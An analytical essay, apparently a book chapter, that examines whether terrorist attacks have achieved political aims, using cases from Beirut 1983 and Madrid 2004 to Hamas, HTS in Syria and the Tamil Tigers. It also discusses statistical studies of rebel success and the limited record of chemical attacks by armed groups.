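On 23 October 1983, suicide bombers drove into the barracks of American and French troops in Beirut, killing 241 Americans and 58 French paratroopers. Callers claimed the attack for a group called Islamic Jihad. Most historians blame the Iranian-backed militants who founded Hezbollah, though Hezbollah denies responsibility. President Reagan said the marines would stay, but they left in February 1984, and the French followed by the end of March.

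Abrahms rates this a total success. The bombing weakened congressional support for the mission, but the marines left only after the Lebanese army collapsed in west Beirut on 6 February and Shia and Druze militias took over that half of the city. Reagan announced the marines' departure the next day. With no army left to support, they had little reason to stay. The bombing probably shortened the mission, but the militias' victory determined when it ended. The multinational force never returned, so the gain lasted.

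Whether the 1983 bombing of the marine barracks in Beirut was terrorism depends on the definition. If terrorism means violence against civilians, the attack does not qualify, because the marines were soldiers supporting one side in a war. The State Department's definition is wider and counts soldiers who are unarmed or off duty as noncombatants. The bombing of the American embassy in Beirut in April 1983 fits the narrower definition better. It killed 63 people, many of them civilian employees, but the marines stayed for another ten months.

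### Southern Lebanon

Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982 and from 1985 occupied a strip along the border. Hezbollah fought it there with ambushes and roadside bombs, killing roughly 20 to 25 Israeli soldiers in a typical year. In February 1997 two helicopters carrying troops to Lebanon collided, killing 73, and mothers of serving soldiers founded a movement to bring the army home. During the 1999 election campaign, Ehud Barak promised to withdraw within a year. He hoped to withdraw under a peace agreement with Syria, but the talks failed, and the army left without one in May 2000.

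Israel would have had much less reason to leave southern Lebanon without Hezbollah's campaign, so this is the clearest success of the disputed cases. But it was mainly a guerrilla success, because it was the deaths of soldiers that turned Israelis against the occupation. Hezbollah also fired rockets at towns in northern Israel, and in April 1996 both sides accepted a written understanding against attacking civilians.

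The gain was long-lasting but not permanent. Israeli troops fought in southern Lebanon for about a month in 2006. They invaded again in October 2024, after a year of cross-border fire that Hezbollah had begun, and still held five positions there after the February 2025 deadline for withdrawal.

Both withdrawals also avoided much of the problem of assurance. The attackers could easily kill these soldiers only while the soldiers were in Lebanon, so leaving made them safer whether or not anyone trusted Hezbollah. In the inequality used earlier, *H*(*p* − *q*) > *C*, complying itself lowered *q*. Withdrawal reduced the danger more for the United States than for Israel, whose northern towns remained within range of Hezbollah's rockets.

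### The Madrid bombings and the Spanish election

On 11 March 2004, three days before Spain's general election, ten bombs exploded on four commuter trains in Madrid and killed 191 people. The conservative Popular Party government had sent about 1,300 troops to Iraq, and the Socialist leader, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, had long promised to withdraw them. On 13 March a video emerged in which a self-declared al-Qaeda spokesman threatened more bloodshed unless Spain left Iraq and Afghanistan. The Socialists won the election by 42.6 percent to 37.7 percent, and the troops were out of Iraq by the end of May.

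Rose and Murphy (2007), in *Does Terrorism Ever Work?*, call the 2004 Madrid train bombings a partial success and an exception to Abrahms's rule that attacks on civilians never achieve their aims. The bombers did not change the government's mind, but voters replaced it. The public also did not conclude that the bombers simply wanted to destroy Spain. In one poll, 49 percent of Spaniards thought withdrawing troops would make Islamist attacks less likely. Rose and Murphy consider the circumstances rare and possibly unique.

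It is uncertain who would have won Spain's 2004 election without the bombs. Rose and Murphy report that the Popular Party led by five points earlier in March. In a reply printed with their letter, Abrahms writes that most of the late leads were within the polls' margin of error, and cites Lago and Montero (2006), whose *The 2004 Election in Spain* describes a "technical tie". Spain bans opinion polls in the last week of a campaign, so no published poll shows where the parties stood just before the attack.

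Real Instituto Elcano's *War, Terrorism and Elections* estimates that the attack and the political atmosphere around it brought out about 1.7 million people who had not planned to vote, kept 300,000 others at home and changed how 1.1 million voted. The Socialists won by about 1.3 million votes, so effects of that size could have decided the result. But *Voting after the Bombings* (Montalvo, 2011) points out that studies based on post-election surveys contradict one another.

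Montalvo used real votes instead. He compared absentee voters, who had cast their ballots before the bombs went off, with people who voted at home afterwards. Because the two groups may always have voted differently, he looked at how much each had changed since the previous election, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Socialists' share rose from 35 to 38 percent among absentee voters and from 34 to 43 percent among voters at home. The rises are 3 and 9 points, and the method attributes the extra 6 points to the attack.

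He concluded that the attack had a large effect on the result. His conclusion assumes that both groups would otherwise have shifted by the same amount. If anger over Iraq had been growing faster among voters at home than among absentee voters, some of the difference would have appeared even without the attack.

His comparison also can't show why voters at home turned against the government. The government had blamed the Basque group ETA and kept doing so as evidence pointed elsewhere. Police had found explosives and a tape of Qur'anic recitation in a van near one of the stations. According to the Tow Center's *The Madrid Attacks and the Election of 2004*, the prime minister told a newspaper editor that he had proof of ETA's involvement, and the foreign minister asked Spain's ambassadors to blame the group. Several reporters thought the government was blaming ETA to limit criticism of its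 role in Iraq.

Abrahms argues that voters were punishing this deception more than the war. Georgina Blakeley's *It's Politics, Stupid* (2006) also gives weight to the previous four years of Spanish politics. Absentee voters had missed both the bombs and the government's account of them, so Montalvo's figures fit either explanation. The deception and the war are also hard to separate as explanations. Blaming ETA was politically useful only because an Islamist attack would have reminded voters of a war most of them opposed.

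Dannenbaum (2011), in *Bombs, Ballots, and Coercion*, distinguishes attacks that help cause a result from attacks that succeed strategically by causing it in the way the attackers planned. He thinks the 2004 Madrid bombings helped Spain's Socialists win the election but did not coerce the voters. In his account, voters chose the party they thought would fight terrorism better, and al-Qaeda had offered no believable assurance that it would stop its attacks.

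Later events support his point about the assurance. On 2 April, after the Socialists had won the election but before they took office, a railway worker found a bomb on the high-speed line between Madrid and Seville. The next day, seven suspects blew themselves up as police surrounded their flat.

There is some evidence that Islamists had foreseen the political effect. A strategy document posted on an Islamist message board four months before the attack identified Spain as the member of the American coalition most likely to withdraw. But the document envisaged attacks on Spaniards in Iraq, and its strategy neither mentioned nor depended on a government misleading the public about a bombing at home.

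If the race really was tied, Spain already had about an even chance of leaving Iraq, and the bombers raised that chance by perhaps half. They also demanded that Spain leave Afghanistan, but it kept its troops there and sent more later that year.

### American troops in Saudi Arabia

Al-Qaeda's demand that American forces withdraw from Saudi Arabia, the site of Islam's two holiest cities, was also largely met. On 29 April 2003, less than two years after the September 11 attacks, the American and Saudi governments announced that almost all of the roughly 5,000 American troops there would leave.

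The official reason for withdrawing most American forces from Saudi Arabia in 2003 was that they had finished their work. Aircraft based there had patrolled southern Iraq to stop Saddam Hussein's air force from flying in the area, and American forces had just overthrown him. The United States moved its regional air command to Qatar, so it stayed in the Gulf.

The official explanation is true but incomplete. American troops were unpopular in Saudi Arabia, and the Saudi government had restricted what they could do from its bases. Paul Wolfowitz, then the deputy defence secretary, said in a May 2003 interview that the troops had helped al-Qaeda recruit and that being able to remove them was a large benefit. So al-Qaeda's hostility was at least one reason to welcome the withdrawal.

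The September 11 attacks probably also contributed indirectly to the withdrawal of American troops from Saudi Arabia. They made an invasion of Iraq politically possible, and the invasion removed the need for the patrols. That is a causal contribution in Dannenbaum's sense but hardly a strategic success, since bin Laden can't have wanted the troops to leave Saudi Arabia as a result of occupying Iraq, another Muslim country. Al-Qaeda did not treat the announcement of the withdrawal as a bargain. Two weeks later, its bombers attacked housing compounds in Riyadh and killed more than 30 people. American troops returned to Saudi Arabia in 2019, when the government feared an attack by Iran.

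### Israeli opinion and local attacks

In single cases like these, too many things could have caused the policy change. Gould and Klor (2010), in *Does Terrorism Work?*, looked for a more general effect by asking whether attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory. They took about 6,500 usable answers from surveys of Jewish Israelis conducted before six elections from 1988 to 2006, and counted the civilians killed in each of 18 districts in the year before each survey.

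Gould and Klor then compared changes between districts. If attacks became more frequent in Hadera but not in Ashkelon, and support for concessions grew faster in Hadera, the attacks were probably responsible, unless something else had affected the two places differently. They tested some of the obvious alternative explanations and found that attacks were not correlated with changes in a district's unemployment or religious make-up, and that a district's political views did not predict how many attacks it would suffer next.

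A linear model showed no effect, but a curved one fitted well. Support for concessions rose with the number of deaths, levelled off and then fell. In 2003, after the deadliest year, the median respondent was 4.2 percentage points more likely to favour concessions than the model predicts for a year without attacks.

In the main model, additional deaths reduced support for concessions once a district had lost 53 people per million residents in a year. Above 105 per million, residents were less willing to make concessions than if there had been no attacks. Only 7 of the 102 combinations of district and year passed the first threshold, and only Jerusalem in 2003 passed the second.

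A version that leaves out the 1988 survey has almost the same shape, and its coefficients show how small the gain is. If *x* is the number of deaths per 1,000 residents, the change in the share supporting concessions is

2.66*x* − 27.16*x*².

At 20 deaths per million (*x* = 0.02), support rises by 4.2 percentage points. The largest possible rise is about 6.5 points, at 49 deaths per million. The formula is useless for much larger attacks. A thousand deaths in a city of a million would make *x* equal to 1 and reduce support by 2,450 percentage points, which is impossible. The data show that the benefit to attackers eventually disappears as deaths increase, but not how people would react to a mass-casualty weapon.

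A more basic limitation is that Gould and Klor's method excludes any national reaction to the attacks, because comparing districts fairly meant removing everything that affected the whole country in a given year. Suppose a bombing in Haifa makes people there 2 points less willing to make concessions and Israelis elsewhere 5 points less willing. The method would show a 3-point rise in Haifa, even though willingness had fallen everywhere.

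National figures from the same surveys are mixed. Between 1999 and 2003, a period that included the worst of the second Palestinian uprising, support for territorial concessions rose from 50 to 55 percent. But support for a Palestinian state fell from 55 to 49 percent, and the share of people who called themselves right-wing rose from 39 to 52 percent.

Attacks also moved votes to the right. Gould and Klor found this in their surveys, and Berrebi and Klor (2008) had found it in election returns. Gould and Klor argue that voters could become more conciliatory and still vote for the right because right-wing parties had moved left. Likud, the main right-wing party, ruled out any Palestinian state in its 1988 platform but by 2009 said it was prepared to give up territory for peace.

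The argument is plausible, but Gould and Klor did not test whether the attacks caused Likud to change. Their best example of a resulting policy is Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in 2005, under a Likud prime minister. If the attacks did push the Israeli right towards compromise, the effect did not last. The coalition that Likud formed in December 2022 claimed that the Jewish people have an exclusive right to the whole land, including the West Bank.

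### Hamas after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel, most of them civilians, and took 251 hostages. The death toll was about 120 per million people in Israel as a whole, higher than the rate at which Gould and Klor's local effect turned negative. Israeli opinion hardened afterward. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Israelis who thought Israel and a Palestinian state could coexist peacefully fell from 35 percent in spring 2023 to 21 percent in 2025.

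Hamas said the aims of its October 2023 attack included the release of prisoners, an end to the blockade of Gaza and protection for the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem. Israel responded with a war that destroyed or damaged most of the buildings in Gaza. By the ceasefire of October 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian dead, a figure that does not separate fighters from civilians. Israel had killed most of the leaders who planned the attack, and its troops held about half of the territory.

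Hamas did get prisoners released. In three rounds of exchanges, in late 2023, early 2025 and October 2025, Israel freed roughly 4,000 Palestinians, some of whom had been serving life sentences for killing Israelis. But Israel had arrested well over half of the 4,000 after the attack, and freeing them only reversed losses that the war had caused.

The exchanges worked because captors can give assurance by returning hostages, whom they can then no longer harm. The two sides can also trade a few people at a time, which limits the damage if either cheats. A group threatening to release nerve gas can give similar assurance only by surrendering the gas.

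The larger dispute concerns diplomatic recognition. Spain, Ireland, Norway and Slovenia recognised a Palestinian state in 2024. Britain, Canada, Australia, Portugal, France and several smaller countries did so in September 2025, bringing the total to about 157 of the 193 UN members. Before then, no member of the G7 group of rich democracies had recognised one.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the September recognitions of a Palestinian state a huge reward for terrorism. A senior Hamas official, Ghazi Hamad, had already described the moves towards recognition as one of the fruits of 7 October. Both statements imply that the attack caused the change in policy. Britain and France had supported a Palestinian state in principle for years, but recognised one only after the attack and the war that followed. Other groups could conclude that a massacre had achieved recognition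 after decades of diplomacy had failed to.

The governments concerned reject this. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said recognition was not a reward for Hamas, because the group could have no part in a future Palestinian government. France and Saudi Arabia had led a declaration that condemned the attack and called on Hamas to disarm and hand power to its rival, the Palestinian Authority. The governments also said they were trying to keep a two-state solution possible, because the war and the spread of Israeli settlements were putting it out of reach.

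Both sides are partly right. Without the attack there would have been no war on this scale, and Britain and France would probably not have recognised Palestine in 2025. But these governments were responding largely to what Israel did in Gaza, not yielding to coercion, since Hamas had not threatened them. That resembles provocation, and Palestinian civilians died as a result. The benefit went to the wider national movement and to Hamas's rivals, while Hamas lost most of its commanders and much of its territory.

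Recognition of Palestine has not created a functioning state. In August 2025 Israel approved a large settlement project that would help cut the West Bank in two. In November the UN Security Council endorsed an American plan under which Hamas would disarm and have no role in governing Gaza, and Palestinian statehood might become possible after reforms. In early 2026 Hamas still had weapons and Israeli troops were still in Gaza. If a Palestinian state were created later, Hamas's attack might look more consequential, but Hamas would not govern that state if the plan were followed.

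### What the apparent successes have in common

In each of these cases, the target country could make the concession and survive, and many of its people already wanted the change.

| Concession | Existing pressure for it | Did complying itself reduce the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Beirut, 1984 | Growing doubts in Congress | Yes, the troops were out of reach |
| Leaving southern Lebanon, 2000 | A protest movement and an election promise | Partly, since rockets could still reach Israel |
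| Leaving Iraq, 2004 (Spain) | Most voters opposed the war | No |
| Leaving Saudi Arabia, 2003 | Saudi discontent, and a finished mission | No |
| Freeing prisoners, 2023–25 | Hostages' families and many other Israelis | Yes, for the hostages who came home |

Existing opposition to a policy lowers *C*, what a government loses by conceding. For Zapatero, *C* was probably negative, since leaving Iraq kept a popular promise. Relying on this opposition also limits what an attacker can gain. Attacks may hasten a withdrawal that a country is already considering, but none of these cases shows them producing a concession that hardly anyone in the target country wanted.

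Attacks over an unpopular policy don't always change it, and a list of apparent successes exaggerates how often they do. On 7 July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Two of them left videos blaming British policy towards Muslim countries, and the war in Iraq was unpopular in Britain too, but British combat operations there continued until 2009. Britain had held an election two months before the bombings, so voters had no early chance to replace the government, and the main opposition party had also supported the invasion.

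## Armed groups that won territory or a state

In the disputed cases, attacks at best pushed a government into changing a policy, but a few armed groups have come to govern a territory or a whole country. Nearly all of them killed civilians before they won, so their victories are the strongest evidence that such killing can lead to power.

### Algeria

The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its war for Algeria's independence from France in November 1954 with perhaps a thousand badly armed fighters. In August 1955 its fighters and villagers they had recruited killed more than 120 people around the port of Philippeville, many of them European civilians. French troops and settlers killed at least 1,200 Muslims in revenge, and some estimates are ten times higher. The governor-general, who had arrived with plans for reform, turned to repression. Ferhat Abbas, the best-known Muslim moderate,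 joined the FLN the next year.

Kydd and Walter would call this provocation, and here it helped the group that used it. The FLN's bombing of cafés in Algiers, which began in September 1956, had more mixed results. French paratroopers took over policing the city and destroyed the FLN's network there by the autumn of 1957. But they used torture, and reports of it turned many people in France and abroad against the war.

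By 1960 French offensives and fortified borders had reduced the FLN inside Algeria to scattered bands. But France had to keep about 400,000 troops there, and a revolt by settlers and army officers in May 1958 had already brought down the Fourth Republic. The new president, Charles de Gaulle, came to think that Algeria was not worth holding, and the French, like the Americans in Beirut, could make their soldiers safe just by leaving. In a referendum in January 1961, 75 percent of voters supported self-determination, and Algeria became independent in July 1962.

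The FLN's army mattered most after France had decided to leave Algeria. Tens of thousands of its soldiers had spent much of the war in Tunisia and Morocco, where French offensives could not reach them. In the summer of 1962 they marched on Algiers, pushed aside guerrillas who had fought inside the country, and put Ahmed Ben Bella in power.

### Palestine

The Irgun, a Jewish underground group led by Menachem Begin, fought British rule in Palestine from 1944. In July 1946 it blew up a wing of the King David Hotel in Jerusalem, which housed the British administration, and killed 91 people, most of them civilians. A year later it hanged two captured British sergeants after Britain executed three of its members. British newspapers and politicians called for the troops to come home.

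But by then Britain had handed the problem to the United Nations. Britain announced in September 1947 that it would withdraw, and left in May 1948. Bruce Hoffman's history *Anonymous Soldiers* (2015) gives the Irgun a large part in the decision to withdraw. William Roger Louis's *The British Empire in the Middle East* (1984) places the decision within a wider retreat by a country that was short of money and dependent on the United States. President Truman was pressing Britain to admit 100,000 Jewish refugees to Palestine, which Arab leaders rejected, and Britain was also leaving India.

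These explanations overlap, because the Irgun's attacks were one reason Palestine was so expensive to hold. Britain kept roughly 100,000 soldiers and police there. The Irgun probably sped up the withdrawal, but historians can't say by how much.

Whatever its share of the credit, the Irgun did not form Israel's first government. The leaders of the Jewish Agency did, under David Ben-Gurion. The Agency already collected money, ran public services and controlled a much larger militia. In June 1948 the new army shelled a ship carrying weapons for the Irgun, and the Irgun soon ceased to exist as a separate force. Its former commander, Menachem Begin, became prime minister in 1977 by winning an election.

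One of the Irgun's attacks on civilians affected who held land. In April 1948 the Irgun and a smaller group killed more than 100 Arab villagers at Deir Yassin, and the news added to the panic in which many Palestinians fled their homes. The attack worked more like brute force than coercion, and it brought lasting control only because Jewish forces were nearby to occupy the land.

### Afghanistan

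The Taliban governed most of Afghanistan from 1996 until an American-led invasion removed them in late 2001. Their leaders regrouped in Pakistan, whose intelligence service had long supported them. Over the next two decades they appointed shadow governors, taxed farmers and traders, and ran courts that many villagers found quicker and less corrupt than the government's.

The Taliban could also fight in the open. In 2015 they took Kunduz and held it for fifteen days against Afghan troops and American air power. *How Rebels Win (and Why They Lose)* (Aronson, Huth and colleagues, 2015) gives this as an example. They continued to attack civilians during the war. In January 2018 a Taliban bomb in an ambulance killed about 100 people in Kabul.

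The United States agreed in February 2020 to withdraw its troops within fourteen months. In return, the Taliban promised to stop groups such as al-Qaeda from using Afghanistan to threaten America. They also largely stopped attacking American troops while continuing to attack the Afghan army. This gave Washington a promise it could check from week to week, which most terrorist groups cannot offer.

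The Afghan government had no part in the agreement and could not survive it. The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul on 15 August. Many army units surrendered under local deals, and the air force could not keep its aircraft flying without American contractors. In 2010, in a report on a RAND study of insurgencies, Inside Defense had noted that governments tend to lose when a foreign backer withdraws support mid-campaign.

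The bombings in Kabul showed that the government could not protect its capital, but they do little to explain the American decision to leave, which followed nearly twenty years of fighting in the countryside without victory.

### From Idlib to Damascus

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) started as the Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, which Ahmed al-Sharaa and others founded early in the civil war. Its suicide bombers killed soldiers and civilians in several cities. According to *UN Security Council removes Jabhat Al Nusra and HTS from sanctions list* (Massoud, 2026), the group formally broke with al-Qaeda in 2016 and merged with others to become HTS in 2017.

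HTS then defeated most of its rivals in the north-western province of Idlib and backed a civilian administration, the Salvation Government, which ran courts and collected taxes and customs duties. HTS also jailed critics and arrested al-Qaeda loyalists. Turkey stationed troops in the province and, in March 2020, agreed a ceasefire with Russia that stopped a Syrian government offensive. HTS then had more than four years to train an army behind the front line.

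President Bashar al-Assad's government decayed over the same period. Its soldiers earned very little, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, which had fought for Assad. HTS and its allies attacked in late November 2024, took Aleppo within days and reached Damascus on 8 December. They promised to leave religious minorities alone and offered conscripts an amnesty, which gave Assad's troops a reason to go home. Mass killing of civilians played little part in the advance, although fighters loyal to the new government took part in killing more than a thousand people, mostly from the Alawite minority, in March 2025.

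Al-Sharaa announced soon after taking power that HTS and the other rebel groups would dissolve, as AFP's *UN Security Council lifts sanctions on Syria’s HTS rebel group* recounts. Foreign governments then removed the restrictions in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The United States revokes its designation of HTS as a Foreign Terrorist Organization |
| November 2025 | The UN Security Council lifts sanctions on al-Sharaa and his interior minister |
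| December 2025 | The United States lifts economic sanctions on Syria |
| February 2026 | The Security Council lifts sanctions on HTS |
| August 2026 | The United States ends its last terrorist designation of HTS and removes Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism |
| November 2026 | President Trump declares Syria eligible for American military aid |

Rubio (2025), in *Revoking The Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation Of Hay'at Tahrir Al-Sham*, cited the group's dissolution and the new government's commitment to fight terrorism as reasons for the revocation. The group's earlier break with al-Qaeda probably made the revocation easier for other countries to accept. But HTS remained under sanctions for eight years after that break, and it began to lose its terrorist designations only after it held the capital.

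The last step in the table is limited. Jewish Insider's *Trump clears Syria to receive U.S. military assistance* (2026) reports that the decision, published on 2 December, does not specify any aid or weapons and leaves other restrictions in place.

Al-Sharaa still did not control all of Syria in July 2026. The Druze province of Sweida and some Kurdish towns were outside his government's control, and Israeli forces occupied land in the south, according to The National's *Syrian President replaces intelligence chief to solve internal power struggle* (2026). Two other founders of the Nusra Front headed the interior ministry and the National Security Council. The authorities had restricted public assembly and discouraged new political parties.

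The National also says that al-Sharaa has promised free elections by 2027. That is hard to reconcile with Syria Direct's *Al-Sharaa’s shakeup* (2026), which describes a five-year transition lasting until about 2030. Syria Direct found growing public anger over prices and poor services. It also found that the governors and ministers al-Sharaa appointed in May 2026 had all belonged to his inner circle or worked with the Salvation Government. The people who had run Idlib were now running much of the country, which helps explain why HTS could govern Damascus.

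### South Africa

The African National Congress (ANC) took power without capturing any territory. South Africa's white minority government banned it in 1960, and the following year ANC leaders founded an armed wing that began by sabotaging buildings and power lines. Later attacks killed more people, and in May 1983 a car bomb outside the air force headquarters in Pretoria killed 19, many of them civilians. The guerrillas had weapons from the Soviet Union and camps in Angola and other African countries, but they never threatened to defeat the army.

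Other pressures hurt the government more. Black townships revolted from 1984, and the economy depended on black workers, who could strike. Foreign banks refused to renew loans in 1985, and several countries imposed sanctions. The end of the Cold War then made the ANC look less dangerous to whites who had feared it as a Soviet ally. President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC in February 1990 and released Nelson Mandela.

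White South Africans, unlike the French or the Americans, mostly had no other country to withdraw to, so the terms of the settlement were especially important. The ANC agreed to protect civil servants' jobs and to share cabinet posts with its main opponents for up to five years. Protecting the jobs lowered *C*, the cost of complying in the earlier inequality, and sharing the cabinet made it harder for the ANC to break its promises. The ANC won about 63 percent of the vote in April 1994 and kept its majority until 2024, when it had to form a coalition.

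The ANC's bombs kept it visible and probably raised its standing among young supporters. But if the government had faced only those bombs, it would have had little reason to give up power.

### The Tamil Tigers and the Islamic State

The Tamil Tigers wanted a separate state in the north and east of Sri Lanka. By 2002, when they signed a ceasefire, they governed much of that area, with their own police, courts, taxes and a small navy. Aronson and colleagues use the Tigers as an example of how quickly a rebel group's fortunes can change. The government launched an all-out offensive in 2006, and by May 2009 three army divisions had surrounded the last Tigers in Mullaitivu district and destroyed them. Many thousands of Tamil civilians died in the final months.

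The Tigers' assassinations had cost them support abroad. India had trained and armed Tamil militants in the 1980s, but it turned against the Tigers and banned them after one of their suicide bombers killed the former prime minister Rajiv Gandhi in 1991. The Tigers' eastern commander broke away in 2004 with several thousand fighters. The Sri Lankan government was fighting on its own soil and had nowhere to withdraw to.

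The Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014, when a garrison much larger than the attacking force fled. At its height it ruled several million people across Iraq and Syria, taxed them, and ran courts and schools. It had most of the advantages that the Taliban and HTS had, but no foreign government protected it. It claimed authority over Muslims everywhere, so its neighbours could not secure peace by giving up a province.

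The Islamic State's violence against civilians helped it frighten opponents and control captured towns. But its killing of Yazidis and Western hostages also helped bring in the American-led coalition, whose aircraft supported the Iraqi army and Kurdish forces. The group lost Mosul in July 2017 and its last village in Syria in March 2019.

### Chemical weapons in wars for territory

Al-Qaeda in Iraq used its chlorine bombs of 2006 and 2007 mostly in or near areas it was trying to control. On 16 March 2007 three suicide bombers attacked in the western province of Anbar. About 350 Iraqi civilians and six soldiers from the US-led coalition needed treatment for gas exposure, according to *Scores of Iraqi Civilians Injured in Terrorist Chlorine Gas Attack* (2007), a US Defense Department news story. Twelve days later two more trucks exploded outside a military centre in Fallujah, injuring 14 American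 soldiers and 57 Iraqis, as DVIDS's *Chlorine Gas, Child-Borne Bombs Show Enemy's Barbarity* reports.

Most people in Anbar were Sunni Arabs, the population al-Qaeda in Iraq claimed to defend. An American general used the attacks to portray the group as Sunnis gassing innocent Sunnis. By mid-2007, a growing backlash from Anbar's tribal leaders and an increase in American troops had pushed the group's main effort east to Diyala province, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

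The gas may have strengthened that backlash but can't have started it, because tribal leaders formed their alliance against the group in September 2006, a month before the first chlorine bomb. Chlorine was also a small part of the campaign. The group set off about two chlorine bombs a month (15 to 20 over nine months), while the Council on Foreign Relations gives an average of about 80 car bombs a month from May 2006.

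The Islamic State put far more effort into chemical weapons. According to UN News, UN investigators found that its weapons department employed more than 1,000 fighters and had a budget of over $1 million a month, and that hundreds of people worked on the chemical programme. The group advertised for scientists, including foreigners, and tested poisons on people.

Counts of its attacks vary with the standard of proof:

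| Source | Area | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| UN investigators | Iraq | At least 13, and 35 more unconfirmed |
| IHS Markit, a research company | Iraq | 48 |
| IHS Markit | Syria | 28 |
| Syrian Network for Human Rights | Syria | 5 |

The UN's confirmed and unconfirmed attacks total 48, the same number that IHS Markit's *Islamic State chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria* (2017) lists for Iraq, perhaps because both used many of the same reports. The Syrian monitoring group counted 132 casualties in the five attacks it recorded, according to *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria* (Rozei, 2024). Eleven people had symptoms of mustard agent exposure in the attack on Marea in September 2015.

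None of these attacks is known to have won the group a town, and it never captured Marea. According to UN News, the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, personally ordered the March 2016 mustard attack on Taza Khurmatu to cause as many casualties as possible. Within two months his fighters had lost Bashir, the nearby village from which they had been shelling Taza Khurmatu.

The Islamic State also seems to have done little to coerce anyone with the weapons. In its magazines and weekly newsletter, the group celebrated even minor operations but appears not to have mentioned the chemical attacks.

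The Tamil Tigers also used chlorine, releasing it against an army camp at East Kiran in June 1990. The gas injured more than 60 soldiers, and some of it drifted back over the Tigers' own fighters. Bruce Hoffman examined the attack in a 2009 article in *Small Wars & Insurgencies*. The Tigers fought for another nineteen years without making gas a regular weapon. They relied on money from Tamils living abroad and hoped for foreign recognition, and using gas could have jeopardized both.

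The clearest evidence that gas can help take territory comes from an attack by a state. In April 2018 Assad's air force dropped chlorine on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, and killed 43 people, according to the OPCW. The rebels there agreed to leave the next day. But government troops had besieged the area for years and just retaken nearly everything around it, so the town would probably have fallen soon anyway. The gas may have saved the government some fighting because its soldiers were ready to move in.

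### What the winners had

The groups that gained and kept power usually had four advantages, though the ANC is a partial exception:

| Group | Fighters able to hold ground | Own taxes and courts | Sanctuary or sponsor | What its opponent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLN | Mostly across the border | Partly, in secret | Tunisia and Morocco | Left |
| Taliban | Yes | Yes | Pakistan | Left, and its local ally collapsed |
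| HTS | Yes | Yes | Turkish troops in Idlib | Collapsed |
| ANC | No | No | African states and the Soviet Union | Negotiated a handover |
| Tamil Tigers | Yes | Yes | India at first, then Tamils abroad | Stayed and won |
| Islamic State | Yes | Yes | No state sponsor | Lost ground, then retook it with foreign help |

The first two advantages, an army and a tax system, are not enough, since the Tigers and the Islamic State had both and still lost. The last column separates winners from losers best, but it is also the most open to hindsight. Few people in October 2024 described Assad's government as ready to collapse. The list also comes from a handful of famous wars, so it needs testing against cases chosen without regard to their outcome.

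Aronson and colleagues provide such a test for the first and third columns. They estimated the yearly size of 247 rebel groups between 1975 and 2014, and recorded whether each group had shelter inside the country, meaning bases, hideouts or towns, and whether its enemies were attacking that shelter. They count an outcome as favourable if the rebels win, obtain a formal concession, or control territory that the government stops contesting.

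Larger forces made a favourable outcome more likely, but only for groups with some shelter. Shelter made defeat less likely whatever the group's size. The model gives these chances for a single year:

| Type of group | Favourable outcome | Draw | Defeat or inability to continue | War continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, mostly secure shelter | 15% | 5% | 4% | 76% |
| Medium, mostly contested shelter | 8% | 13% | 15% | 64% |
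| Small, mostly secure shelter | 3% | 17% | 11% | 69% |
| Weak, struggling to find shelter | 6% | 26% | 52% | 17% |

The weakest groups do better in any one year than small groups with secure shelter, but the small, secure groups usually survive to try again. If a group's circumstances never changed, its eventual chance of a favourable outcome would be its yearly chance divided by the total chance that the war ends that year. For a large, secure group that is 15 ÷ (15 + 5 + 4), or about 63 percent. The same calculation gives 22 percent for the medium groups, 10 percent for the small, secure ones and 7 percent for the weakest.

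These figures make winning look easier than it is, because a favourable outcome can be a limited concession and can later be reversed. The Tamil Tigers' gains in 2002 were favourable in this sense, but by 2009 the group no longer existed. Success may also partly explain a group's size, since people join groups that already seem to be winning. The study is a working paper, and some of its troop numbers are interpolated.

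It found that, with military strength held constant, rebels who killed more civilians were less likely to end the war in a draw but no more likely to gain concessions or win. This result is less favourable to terrorism than the victories in Algeria and Afghanistan might suggest. Fortna's comparison of rebel groups was even less favourable, though her measure covered only systematic bombing.

RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a study of 89 insurgencies, supports the column on sanctuary. It found that insurgents need outside support and a safe refuge to survive, and do better when the host offers that refuge willingly. It also found that terrorism often backfires. But weak insurgencies won half of the decided cases, which seems to contradict the importance of large forces. RAND's explanation is that a weak group can win if the government is also weak or incompetent, or if the cause behind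 the revolt is strong enough. That supports the last column of the list and fits South Africa, where the ANC's cause was far stronger than its army.

Aronson and colleagues found that, among rebellions that lasted at least a year, longer wars were no more likely to end well for the rebels. Waiting worked for the Taliban because their strongest enemy, the United States, could withdraw. The Tamil Tigers fought the Sri Lankan army in its own country for more than a quarter of a century before it destroyed them.

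## When killing is the aim and not the means

The groups that won territory needed living people to tax, recruit and govern. An attacker who only wants people dead doesn't need them alive, and can ignore most of the obstacles that defeat coercion. Such an attacker doesn't have to explain a demand, keep a promise or let the victims know who is killing them. It also doesn't matter that the target can't save itself by yielding, because the attacker isn't seeking concessions.

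Failed coercion is therefore poor evidence about attackers whose aim is to kill, though failures to build a working weapon are still relevant. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) distinguishes traditional terrorists, who use violence as a means, from people who see mass killing as the goal. After researching more than 270 alleged cases, he concluded that some people had wanted to kill on a huge scale but lacked the capability. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) note that an attempt to kill everyone may not meet strict definitions of terrorism, since it need not coerce anybody or send a message.

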